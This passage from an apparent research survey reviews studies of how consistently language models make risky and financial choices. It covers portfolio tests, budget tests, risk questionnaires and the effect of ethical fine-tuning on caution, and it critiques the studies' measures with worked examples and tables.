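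Qwen (51.6%) and Grok (24.3%) account for most of the navigation figure. Qwen still made its usual decision in every navigation trial, so a model's decisions can be consistent even if its beliefs aren't. However, this 100% score may only mean that Qwen's decisions hardly depended on its ratings, since a model that always did the same thing would get the same score.

The navigation ratings are hard to compare with the others, because each model rated a flight it had just flown. Two flights from the same starting point can go differently and deserve different ratings. Dividing the typical deviation by the average rating also makes variation look larger when ratings are low. A typical deviation of 5 points is 50% of an average rating of 10, but only 10% of an average rating of 50.

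The measure of caution in navigation is questionable too. The wind pushes the drone left or right. Moving up or down doesn't counteract that, but it can take the drone around a wall, so some of what counts as caution may be a choice of route.

### A stable order of models

A model's decisions can also be consistent across domains, in the sense that a model that is cautious in one task is cautious in the others. Sun and colleagues tested this with a further 100 trials per task under randomly varied conditions. For each model and task, they fitted a formula that relates the decision Y, from 1 (most cautious) to 5 (boldest), to the reported risk x, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

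P(Y ≤ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ(k) − βx)))

The thresholds θ(k) determine where one decision gives way to the next. The slope β is the model's sensitivity to risk, and a more negative slope means that the model becomes cautious more quickly as the reported risk rises. Risk attitude is the expected decision averaged over all levels of reported risk:

attitude = ∫ E(Y | x) dx, for x from 0 to 1

The table lists the models in each task from most cautious to boldest:

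| Task | Most cautious | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Boldest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Claude | DeepSeek | Gemini | Qwen | GPT-5.2 | Grok |
| Triage | Grok | Claude | DeepSeek | Gemini | Qwen | GPT-5.2 |
| Investment | Grok | Claude | DeepSeek | Gemini | Qwen | GPT-5.2 |

The models rank in the same order of caution in triage and investment. Navigation differs only because Grok, the most cautious model in the other two tasks, is the boldest there. Including Grok lowers the rank correlation between navigation and either of the other tasks from 1 to 0.33 by Kendall's measure, which compares the order of every pair of models.

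This pattern probably doesn't come from excluding a model after seeing its results, which can make a pattern look stronger than it is. If the order of five models were random on each of the three tasks, all three orders would match once in 14,400 times. If the researchers could drop any one of the six models, the chance would be at most one in 2,400.

Sensitivity to risk was less stable, and the models' ranking on it changed between tasks. An invented example shows how this can happen while their ranking by attitude stays the same. The numbers are expected decisions on the five-point scale.

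| Task and model | Reported risk 20 | Reported risk 50 | Reported risk 80 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, model P | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Triage, model Q | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Investment, model P | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Investment, model Q | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

P is more cautious than Q on average in both triage and investment, but P responds more strongly to risk in triage and Q responds more strongly in investment. From the triage results alone, a reader would correctly predict that P holds the safer portfolio on average, but would wrongly predict that P cuts its holdings faster when the market becomes dangerous.

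Sun and colleagues interpret the stable order as evidence that each model has a general disposition towards risk. A habit of giving high ratings could produce the same order. Suppose two models always agree on how urgently to treat a patient, but one rates a patient's risk at 60 and the other rates it at 80. When both report a risk of 80, the first model's patient is sicker and gets a more urgent level, so the second model seems more willing to take risks. If the second model inflates its ratings in every task, it will seem more willing to take risks in every task. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving all the models the same risk score instead of asking for their own.

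The 100 people varied much more in their attitudes than the six models, which clustered near the human average. Sun and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback averages out the differences between people. Sample size probably explains part of the difference in spread, because six draws from a bell curve span about 2.5 standard deviations on average, while a hundred span about 5. Sample size doesn't explain why the models cluster near the human average, though six models from six companies are a small sample to generalise from.

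### General principles and concrete cases

The domains rank differently when consistency means agreement between the principles a model endorses and its choices in concrete cases. Gu and colleagues compared the two in five categories of preference, asking 23 general questions in 11 wordings each and then testing the same principles in 124 concrete prompts. A model that favours a principle in 9 of 11 general answers (0.82) but only 5 of 10 concrete ones (0.50) would have a deviation of 0.32.

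They also calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If a model favours the principle with probability p in general and q in concrete cases, the divergence is

D = q · log(q/p) + (1 − q) · log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Gu and colleagues use base-10 logarithms and add 0.001 to each denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The averages for the two models they compared were as follows:

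| Category | General questions | GPT-4.1, deviation | Gemini 2.0 Flash, deviation | GPT-4.1, divergence | Gemini 2.0 Flash, divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | 4 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Risk | 6 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| Equality and fairness | 5 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Reciprocity | 4 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 1.31 | 0.14 |
| Miscellaneous | 4 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 1.23 |

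Both models deviated least on fairness. GPT-4.1 deviated most on reciprocity, which concerns how people return good or bad treatment, while Gemini deviated most on the miscellaneous questions, which include cooperation and environmental ethics. Risk, the category closest to finance, had the second-largest deviation for GPT-4.1 and the second-smallest for Gemini. The Spearman correlation between the two models' category rankings was only 0.2.

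Even for a single model, the ranking of domains depends on the measure. Moral questions are GPT-4.1's second most consistent category by simple deviation but its second least consistent by divergence. This is because divergence gives much more weight to departures from a principle the model always endorsed in general. A fall from 1.00 to 0.50 gives a divergence of about 1.2, while an equal fall from 0.75 to 0.25 gives about 0.24. Gu and colleagues take GPT-4.1's higher divergence as a sign of deeper changes in its reasoning, but it could simply mean that its general answers were more one-sided.

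With so few questions per category, one odd result can also change an average a lot. GPT-4.1's deviation was 1.00, the largest possible, on one of the six risk questions, and between 0.17 and 0.50 on the others. Without that one question, its average for risk drops from 0.47 to 0.36, close to the average for the miscellaneous category.

Not every deviation is a contradiction. GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and it steered a car into one person to spare five. It refused when the car would hit two people instead of one. Gu and colleagues count this as a deviation, but someone can accept one death to prevent five without accepting two. In another pair of prompts, the only difference was a remark that most players had recently chosen the gamble. Adding a second victim and adding that remark are not equally hard tests of a principle, so a category's score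 depends partly on which changes the researchers made.

The comparison excludes Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions on average, and so endorsed too few principles to compare with its concrete choices.

### Budget tests across domains

Earlier budget tests did not find finance less consistent, though they could hardly have detected a difference. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* covered four domains with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model. In each, the model divided 100 points between two goods at changing prices:

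- two risky assets
- a payment today and another in a month
- money for itself and money for a stranger
- meat and tomatoes

*Revealed Rationality* ran the 25 decisions in each domain 100 times and found an average consistency score above 0.997 in all four domains. The averages therefore differed by less than 0.003, too little to rank the domains. A mechanical rule, such as always spending 50 points on each good, would score a perfect 1 in every domain.

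The wording of the prices mattered more. Scores fell significantly when the researchers replaced "1 point = X units" with "Y points = 1 unit", and they also fell when the model had to pick from 11 listed bundles. Changing the temperature or assigning the model an age or gender made no such difference. In a parallel experiment, the 347 human participants scored lower than the model.

Later models did not all do best in the same domain. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, repeated the risk and social tasks with four newer models:

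| Chooser | Risk | Social |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.953 | 0.968 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.980 | 0.994 |
| People, averages in earlier studies | 0.881 to 0.980 | 0.860 to 0.967 |

The two larger models scored slightly higher on risk, and the two smaller ones on sharing money with a stranger. The smaller models were also more sensitive to the procedure. Their scores fell when Wang and colleagues put all 25 decisions in one prompt or offered a list of 21 options instead of letting the models name an amount. GPT-4o's and DeepSeek's scores didn't depend on whether the decisions came together or one at a time.

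Studies conflict on whether assigning a model a role affects its consistency. Wang and colleagues found that assigning an occupation had no significant effect, while *Revealed Rationality* cites a 2025 experiment by Wen in which roles such as economist or biotechnology expert substantially reduced consistency. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that the results of such tests depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the domain.

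Moral choices look far less consistent in Seror's budget test of 39 models from 2024 or earlier. Nine models were more consistent than 90% of random choosers, but about four would have been by luck alone. Seven of the nine, including one as small as Llama 3.2 1B, beat 95% of random choosers, and two of those beat 99%. So some models did choose consistently, but most couldn't be told apart from random choosers at these thresholds.

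Seror's 160 rounds, with five answers to weigh in every option, gave models many more opportunities to contradict themselves than GPT-3.5 had in its 25 rounds with two goods. GPT-3.5's near-perfect scores therefore don't show that models are more consistent about money than about morals. Wasson and colleagues found in 2026 that newer models often fail to rank moral violations consistently, but they didn't ask the same models comparable financial questions.

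Researchers also use the word "domain" loosely in these tests. Three of GPT-3.5's four domains involved dividing money, and the fourth was a choice between meat and tomatoes. If finance means any choice about money, only the food domain is left for comparison. If finance means investing, the risk task is the closest match, and the two larger models that Wang and colleagues tested scored 1.000 on it.

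### A questionnaire on five kinds of risk

A person's willingness to take risks depends on the kind of risk. The Domain-Specific Risk-Taking scale, a questionnaire from 2002, asks people how likely they are to do things such as moving to a new city or cheating on an exam. In *Quantifying Risk Propensities of Large Language Models*, Zeng, Liang and colleagues (2024) gave a version with ten items in each of five domains to 12 models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 Turbo and several small open-weight models. Scores range from 20 to 100, where 100 means "extremely likely" on every item.

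| Domain | Average of 12 models | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recreation | 69.5 | 52 | 82 |
| Social | 66.0 | 52 | 74 |
| Finance | 55.0 | 36 | 80 |
| Health and safety | 33.0 | 20 | 52 |
| Ethics | 22.3 | 20 | 28 |

The models disagree with one another most about financial risk, where 44 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2 3B. This spread doesn't measure how stable each model's own answers are, since it would be just as wide if every model gave the same answers each time. The narrow spread in ethics is also weak evidence of stability, because most models answered "extremely unlikely" to nearly everything and scored close to the minimum.

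Zeng and colleagues checked stability by giving six models the questionnaire five times. GPT-3.5 Turbo's total stayed between 54.8 and 55.6, while Llama 3.2 3B's ranged from 58 to 64. But these totals combine all five domains, so a model could become ten points bolder in finance and ten points more cautious in social matters without changing its total.

The scores can be used to check the stable order that Sun and colleagues found. Ranking the 12 models by boldness in finance and in health gives a rank correlation of about 0.91. This agreement resembles the identical orders in triage and investment, though smoking a pack a day and sorting patients are very different decisions. The correlation between finance and social risk is only about 0.27. Qwen2.5 7B, for example, was the second-boldest model in finance and the second most cautious in social matters. The weaker correlation suggests that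 a model's caution doesn't extend to every kind of risk.

Researchers have since adapted the questionnaire in ways that could make comparisons between domains more informative. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) used a 30-item version with Qwen2.5 7B and several variants trained towards different attitudes to risk. The model rates both how likely it is to do something and how risky the activity seems, so a reluctance to invest can be distinguished from a belief that investing is dangerous. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) splits finance in two, with separate descriptions of someone who bets a large sum on a hand of cards and someone who puts much of their income into a speculative stock. On the older questionnaire, a model that rejects all gambling but readily buys volatile shares would get a middling finance score that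 describes neither attitude.

### How far a ranking of domains holds

In these studies, the ranking of domains by consistency changes with the model and the measure. Fairness comes closest to a stable rank, since both models that Gu and colleagues compared deviated least there, but two models and five questions are weak evidence. The hypothesis that financial choices are the least consistent has some support from Sun and colleagues, who found that three of six models were least consistent in investment decisions. But risk ranks differently for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and financial choices don't rank last in the budget tests.

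Testing more models would not settle the matter, because Sun and colleagues represent each domain with a single task. Their finance result might apply to financial choices in general, or only to dividing a portfolio based on 60 price movements. Choosing a mortgage or deciding whether to insure a house could give a different result. A fair test would need many tasks in each domain, with options about equally far apart in the model's own ranking, since any model is less consistent when it is nearly indifferent.

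## What do models do when the choice is about money?

Models almost never choose an investment that is worse than another in every respect, and they usually rank investments consistently. How strongly they prefer one investment to another and how much return they give up for safety depend much more on how the question is asked.

### Twelve models and 170 portfolios

Buchanan and Foster tested seven open-weight and five closed models in June 2026, none of which reasoned before answering. Each question described two portfolios by their expected annual return and standard deviation (roughly, how far a year's return typically lands from the average), and the model answered with one letter. The 170 different portfolios had expected returns from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%. The questions left out the investor's age, wealth and aims because the researchers wanted to know what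 a model chooses when its instructions leave the choice open.

They ran six tests. Three of them check completeness, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The other three are:

- **Reflexivity:** If both options are the same portfolio, the model should pick each half the time.
- **Monotonicity:** The model should prefer a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk.
- **Continuity:** Suppose the model prefers portfolio A to B and B to C. If C gradually turns into A, there should be a point on the way at which the model is indifferent between the changing portfolio and B.

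All twelve models scored a perfect 1 on monotonicity and continuity. The continuity test is lenient, since a model passes if it prefers the changing portfolio at one of the points checked and B at another. The other scores varied more:

| Model | Completeness | Reflexivity | Transitivity | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 1.000 | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 |
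| Gemma 4 31B | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 1.000 | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.996 | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.902 | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.758 | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.970 | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.964 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4o | 0.998 | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 |
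| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 |

The transitivity score covers only triples in which the model prefers A to B and B to C, so answering at random would score 0.5. Claude 4.5 Haiku did worst, preferring C to A in about one in seven of these triples. Some of these cycles may be sampling error, because the researchers estimated Haiku's preference in each pair from 25 answers, and a sample that small can easily point the wrong way when two options are nearly tied.

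### The order holds better than the strength

The models were weakest on reflexivity and independence, which both concern things that should make no difference to an investor. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.836 on reflexivity, which corresponds to splitting its picks between two identical portfolios about 58 to 42. Six models scored below 0.01, meaning they nearly always picked the portfolio in the same position.

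Buchanan and Foster argue that this bias has no economic consequence, because an investor offered two identical portfolios gets the same thing either way. In their appendix, they count how often an open-weight model picked the same position in both orders, meaning that position rather than content decided the choice. This contradicts their statement that position matters only when the portfolios are identical.

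| Type of pair | Decided by position | Range across the seven models |
|---|---|---|
| One portfolio has a higher return and lower risk | 0% | 0% |
| One portfolio has a higher return and higher risk | 14.0% | 4.4% to 20.0% |
| Both have equal utility by the model's own fitted ranking | 42.0% | 26.7% to 58.9% |

The middle row describes ordinary investment decisions, and position decided about one in seven of them.

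Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others changed the odds between the original two in every model. Gemma 4's score of 0.122 means the odds changed by a factor of about 15. If the model had picked one portfolio 95% of the time, a shift of that size against it would lower its share to 55%, and it would still be preferred. If the model had picked it 80% of the time, its share would fall to 21%, and the preference would reverse. So the strength of a model's preferences is unstable, but their order changes only when the initial preference was not very strong.

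The scores measure shifts in logits, so they make models whose logits respond strongly to money look worse than they are. An extra percentage point of expected return, with risk held constant, adds about 1.48 to the logit in Gemma 4 but only 0.039 in Llama 3.1 8B. In terms of expected return, the third portfolio shifts Gemma 4's comparison by roughly 1.8 percentage points and Llama's by roughly 4.2, though the conversion is approximate because the published scores are averages. By this measure Gemma 4, which has the lowest independence score of the twelve, is steadier than Llama 3.1 8B, which has the highest. Buchanan and Foster found a similar effect when they trained three versions of one model to respond to money with strengths of 1, 2 and 4. The independence score fell from 0.948 to 0.857 to 0.496 as the strength increased.

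### How much return a model gives up for safety

To estimate risk aversion, Buchanan and Foster assume that a model values a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in percent, as

V = μ − βR, where R = σ² + μ²

When β = 0, only the expected return matters, and a higher β means more risk aversion. After the correction for position, the difference between two portfolios' logits should equal the difference in their V multiplied by κ, the strength of response just described.

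Suppose fund A returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and fund B returns 10% with a standard deviation of 30%. R is then 125 for A and 1,000 for B. Fund B has the higher value if 5 is greater than 875β, that is, if β is below about 0.0057.

All twelve models had a positive β, so all were risk averse, but the estimates ranged from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3. By these estimates GPT-4o, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 prefer fund A, and the other eight prefer fund B. Models from the same developer can differ in how risk averse they are. β is 0.007 for GPT-4o and 0.004 for GPT-4o mini, and it is 0.0079 for Google's Gemma 2 and 0.0045 for Gemma 4.

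Two models can also differ greatly in how strong their preferences are. According to the fitted values, Gemma 4 picks fund B about 84% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B picks fund A only 53% of the time. Gemma 4 leans slightly towards the second option on average, so it picks B 90% of the time when B comes second and 74% when B comes first. Llama has a smaller lean towards the first option, but its preference between the funds is so weak that the order determines which one it picks more often. It picks A 57% of the time when A comes first, and B 51% of the time when B comes first.

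### Disagreement between models and inconsistency within one

When two models give a saver conflicting advice, they may have stable but different attitudes to risk. In that case she can pick the model whose attitude is closest to hers. Measured attitudes won't help her choose if a model's advice changes when she rephrases her question, because the attitude then depends on the phrasing.

Buchanan and Foster's appendix has the data to compare the two problems in the open-weight models. Besides the original question, the researchers used a compact list of the same figures and a version with a few neutral wording changes, such as "select" for "choose". The table gives β multiplied by 1,000.

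| Model | Original | Compact list | Changed words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 11.4 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1 | 0.2 | 5.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.9 | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.8 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.5 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 3.3 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.6 |

Llama 3.1 8B is the second most risk-averse model with the original question, almost indifferent to risk with the compact list, and the most risk-averse with the changed wording. The wording alone would make three of the seven models (Ministral, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2) switch between funds A and B.

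Taken together, the seven averages are weak evidence that the models differ, because they are spread about as widely as they would be if every model had the same attitude to risk and rewording moved the estimates at random. But most of the movement from rewording comes from Ministral and Llama 3.1 8B, which respond least to return. β is calculated by dividing by κ, so it becomes unreliable when κ is close to zero, much as the estimated price of a hotel amenity became very large when the room rate hardly affected the choice. Among the other five models, the differences between models are clearly larger than the effects of rewording. The claim that the choice of developer changes the portfolio is therefore sound for some pairs of models but unsupported for others.

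Buchanan and Foster had four of the smaller models explain themselves before choosing, and the average position bias grew in all four. In Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 0.17 to 2.63 logits. In Qwen 3 8B, it also switched from the first option to the second. Estimated risk aversion fell by over 40% in Llama and Ministral and rose by about a quarter in Gemma 2 and Qwen. These are small models prompted to explain themselves, so the results are weak evidence about larger models trained to reason.

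### Training a model to a chosen attitude

Someone who dislikes a model's attitude to risk can try to change it by fine-tuning, which means further training on selected examples. Buchanan and Foster did this with Llama 3.1 8B. They chose a target β*, and for each pair of portfolios calculated the logit gap that a chooser with that attitude should have:

target gap = κ(Δμ − β*ΔR)

Here Δ is the difference between the two portfolios. Training reduced the average squared distance between the model's gaps and these targets. The researchers added penalties for favouring a position, for putting probability on tokens other than the permitted answers, and for changing the odds between two portfolios when a worse third one appeared. Training took about 0.9 hours for one target and 2.5 hours for the other.

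On pairs of portfolios that were not in the training data, the results were very close to the targets:

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Estimated β | Reflexivity | Transitivity | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0091 | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| Target 0.0001 | 0.000087 | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.948 |
| Target 0.0045 | 0.004560 | 0.987 | 0.958 | 0.800 |

The researchers state that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but both lie outside when the intervals are calculated from the published standard errors. The misses hardly matter in practice. In the two-fund example, the larger miss changes the comparison by the equivalent of 0.05 percentage points of return.

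An earlier version of the training, which used only the logit targets without most of the penalties, also produced the intended risk aversion. But for the lower target, reflexivity was only 0.606 and independence 0.355. So a model can have the intended risk aversion on average and still be swayed by position and irrelevant options, unless the training addresses these faults directly. Even with the penalties, the version with the higher target gave circular preferences on five of 120 chains.

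The test questions had the same form as the training questions, so the results show that the attitude carries over to new portfolios, but not that it would hold with different wording or apply to choosing a mortgage. Wording is a concern because the estimate for the untrained version of this model varied widely between the three phrasings.

### Money now or later

Most financial decisions also involve waiting. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, first measured patience with a standard set of 27 questions that offer a smaller sum now or a larger one later. Psychologists usually fit the answers with a curve in which a sum r paid after t days is worth

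V = r / (1 + kt)

People typically have a k of about 0.013, so $100 in 30 days is worth about $72 to them today. The models' values were below 0.005, which makes the same payment worth at least $87 to them. By this measure, the models were several times more patient than people. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning made the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model less patient and the 8-billion-parameter one more patient.

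The second test gave each of 30 models 960 investment prompts. Each prompt offered a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum ($100,000, $300,000 or $500,000) in ten years. Some prompts also included a deadline by which the investor needed the money. If she needs it within three years, for example, the ten-year option pays out too late, so the model should take the $20,000. Unusual patience doesn't explain a wrong answer here, because even the most patient investor gains nothing from money that arrives after her deadline.

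Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the model that Rios-Sialer and colleagues studied most closely, picked the option that could not meet the deadline 47% to 53% of the time when the deadline fell between one and five years. The split was even because the model's answers depended on which option came first and both orders were equally common, not because it chose at random. Changing the labels or the size of the later reward had almost no effect. The size shouldn't matter here, because a larger reward is no more useful if it comes too late.

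When the prompt gave no deadline, the same model kept its preference when the order of the options was swapped. A researcher who tested only that condition would have concluded that the model wasn't sensitive to order. Adding one relevant fact, the deadline, revealed the sensitivity.

Only closed models from the leading developers handled the deadlines well. The Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and o3 made the sensible choice 95% to 100% of the time. But the smaller Claude models used a simple two-way rule that failed at longer horizons, so their near-perfect scores at short deadlines are a poor guide to how they would handle long-term choices such as retirement planning.

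### Sharing money and looking for work

Cook (2025), of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, studied two other kinds of economic choice. In the first, a model decides how to divide a sum between itself and someone else. Most models favoured an equal split. A common formula for this behaviour, by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, subtracts a penalty for inequality from the chooser's own payoff. If the chooser has at least as much as the other person, its utility is

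U = own − b(own − other)

Suppose a chooser has $10 to divide and keeps x dollars, where x is at least 5. Its utility is U = x − b(2x − 10), where b measures its aversion to inequality. U rises with x if b is below 0.5, so the chooser keeps everything, and falls with x if b is above 0.5, so the chooser splits the money equally. The models' estimated aversion to inequality was stronger than that of people in similar experiments.

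An equal split on its own is weak evidence of how much a model dislikes inequality, because any value of b above 0.5 produces one, as does a habit of answering "half each". Cook found that the preference for equal splits was easy to change. Models moved towards taking the larger payoff when he hid the social setting or adjusted their internal activity during the choice. Assigning them personas had less effect. The shift after hiding the social setting isn't necessarily inconsistent, since a model that cares about another person's share has no reason to take less when the question no longer seems to involve another person.

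The second task was a job search, based on a model by the economist John McCall. An unemployed worker receives wage offers one at a time and must accept each one or wait for another. A more patient worker holds out for a higher wage. Suppose that weekly offers are spread evenly between $0 and $1,000, that there is no unemployment benefit, and that an accepted job lasts forever. A worker who values next week's income at 90% of this week's should accept anything above about $627. If the figure is 99%, the threshold rises to about $868. A researcher can therefore infer the worker's discount rate from the offers they accept and reject.

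Cook could estimate discounting in this way, but some models' decisions did not fit any consistent preference. For instance, a worker who accepts $700 but turns down $750 in the same circumstances has no threshold from which to estimate discounting. Cook's attempts to steer the models also worked less reliably here than in the sharing games. Similarly, in the deadline test, a model that answered a simple question consistently became inconsistent when the question required one more step.

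### Fifty models and a "risk persona"

The largest of these studies reaches a more favourable conclusion. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, tested 50 models and report that each has a remarkably stable "risk persona". (The study isn't independent confirmation of *How Ethical Should AI Be?* (2024), which is an earlier version of the same work with 30 models and fewer tasks.) They asked each question 100 times, using five methods:

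- The model says whether it is risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-loving.
- It rates its willingness to take risks from 0 to 10.
- It decides how much of $10 to bet on a gamble with a 67% chance of losing the bet and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the bet.
- It picks one of six coin flips, from a certain 28 to an even chance of 2 or 70.
- It divides $100 between a stock index fund and a Treasury bond, given their past returns and standard deviations.

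The best evidence for stability comes from raising the stakes. In the choice between the fund and the bond, the models' ranking at $100 accounted for 73% of the variation in their ranking at ten times the stakes and 95% at a hundred times. For the $10 gamble and the coin flips, the figures were between 45% and 64%. The models' descriptions of themselves also predicted their choices to some extent. Ouyang and colleagues found that only about half of the possible links between descriptions and tasks were statistically significant, but all of those ran in the expected direction.

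Raising the stakes leaves the rest of the question unchanged, however, so it tests whether a model answers one question consistently. A persona should also show up across different questions, and there the evidence is much weaker. The published averages for the 50 models give a correlation of about 0.3 between the $10 gamble and the fund, about 0.2 between the coin flips and the fund, and close to zero between the gamble and the coin flips. Individual models can look bold in one task and timid in the next:

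| Model | Bet on the $10 gamble | Coin flip (1 safest, 6 riskiest) | Share in the fund (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea-Lion 7B | 6.00 | 6.00 | 9.00 |
| RakutenAI 7B | 1.00 | 5.00 | 8.00 |
| ChatGLM 6B | 5.15 | 1.00 | 7.40 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00 | 2.91 | 6.97 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.56 | 2.71 | 6.87 |
| Average of all 50 | 4.34 | 3.47 | 5.92 |

The order of the options may explain some of this. The list ran from the safest coin flip to the riskiest, so a model that always picks the last option looks extremely risk-seeking, and one that always picks the first looks extremely cautious. Sea-Lion picked the last option every time, although the one before it had the same expected return and less risk. ChatGLM picked the first every time, yet put more than the average into the fund.

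The ambiguous wording of the $10 gamble may also have affected the results. OpenAI's o1-preview bet $4.10 on average, with a standard deviation of $4.85. That is almost the largest standard deviation possible for answers between $0 and $10, so the model must nearly always have bet close to $0 or close to $10. If the winner keeps the bet and gets two and a half times as much on top, each dollar bet gains 15.5 cents on average, and someone who cares only about the average should bet all $10. If the payout includes the original bet, each dollar loses 17.5 cents on average, and the same person should bet nothing. The split may reflect the lack of a settled attitude, but a model with one stable attitude could also give both answers if it read the question differently from one attempt to the next.

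Mistral 7B's descriptions of its own attitude to risk also differ between two tables, without explanation. In one table, 54% of its answers describe it as risk-neutral. In the other, which comes from the same question, none do, and 54 of 89 describe it as risk-loving. Either the model's self-description is unstable or one of the tables contains an error.

Ouyang and colleagues show that models differ and that many give the same answer to a question when the amounts of money change. These findings are useful to anyone using a model for one well-defined task. They don't show that a score on one task predicts how the model will treat risk in general, although the word "persona" suggests that it does.

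### Does ethical training make models cautious?

Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned five models on 178 examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers, and report that this made them more risk averse. Mistral 7B, which had the weakest ethical training to begin with, changed the most. They also trained separate versions of it on each of the three qualities:

| Version of Mistral 7B | Willingness to take risks | Bet on the $10 gamble | Coin flip | Share in the fund |
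|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.28 | 5.65 | 4.50 | 5.84 |
| Harmless | 6.27 | 3.62 | 4.05 | 5.40 |
| Helpful | 7.02 | 4.71 | 2.00 | 6.92 |
| Honest | 6.03 | 3.77 | 2.00 | 6.26 |
| All three | 4.05 | 1.05 | 2.00 | 3.49 |

The version trained on all three qualities was more cautious in every task. Training on one quality had mixed effects. The helpful version rated itself more willing to take risks and put more into the fund than the original did.

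The researchers then told each version to act as a risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse agent. The original bet $8.76, $7.16 and $1.78 respectively on the $10 gamble. The version trained on all three qualities bet nothing in every case, and always picked the second-safest coin flip. Ouyang and colleagues interpret this as a lasting bias towards caution that a prompt can't easily override. But the model may simply have become worse at following instructions, since it gave the same answers under opposite ones. The training also seems to have damaged other abilities, because the model's score on a test of recognising sentiment fell from 70% to 17%.

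The general claim is that a 10% rise in a model's ethics score lowers its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%. This is based on 500 answers from each of five models, and repeating the questions would not make up for the small number of models. GPT-4o adds little information about this relationship because its ethics scores were already above 90% and barely changed. Across a wider set of models, an outside ranking of safety explained only 8% to 9% of the variation in two measures of risk. The link between ethical training and caution is plausible, but its size is very uncertain.

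To test whether the caution affects practical work, Ouyang and colleagues had versions of Mistral read transcripts of large American companies' earnings calls and forecast whether each company would increase its capital spending. Scores ran from −1 for a substantial decrease to 1 for a substantial increase. The original model averaged 0.124, and the version trained on all three qualities averaged 0.001. That version's forecasts also had no statistically significant relation to the companies' later spending, whereas the honest version's did. The researchers warn that heavily trained models could lead firms to invest too little. However, they scored "no information is provided" as zero, the same as a forecast of no change, so an average near zero could also come from a model that mostly declined to forecast.

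## Why might financial choices be less consistent than others?

Models may be no less consistent about finance than about anything else. If they are less consistent, an explanation has to show both how choices become inconsistent and why this happens more with money than with, say, medicine. Experiments support some of the mechanisms below as causes of inconsistency, but none of these experiments compares finance with another domain. Any claim that these mechanisms affect financial choices more is therefore still a conjecture.

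### Options that are nearly tied

Most investment decisions trade return against safety, which can leave two options almost equal. Buchanan and Foster introduce their method with a menu of this kind. Portfolio A has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and portfolio B has 12% and 20%. A standard textbook formula values a portfolio at its expected return μ minus half the investor's risk aversion, a, times the variance:

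U = μ − (a/2) · σ²

With percentages written as decimals, A is worth 0.05 − 0.005a and B is worth 0.12 − 0.02a, where a is the investor's risk aversion. They tie when 0.07 = 0.015a, so a is about 4.7. Investors less risk-averse than that choose B, and more risk-averse investors choose A.

Suppose a model is slightly bolder than that, so B's logit is 0.2 higher than A's, and listing A first adds 0.5 to A's logit. The table shows how often the model picks B at temperature 1, with two larger logit gaps for comparison. The numbers are hypothetical.

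| Logit gap in favour of B | Picks B without the order effect | Picks B with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 43% |
| 1 | 73% | 62% |
| 4 | 98% | 97% |

The same order effect reverses the majority choice in the top row and hardly matters in the bottom one.

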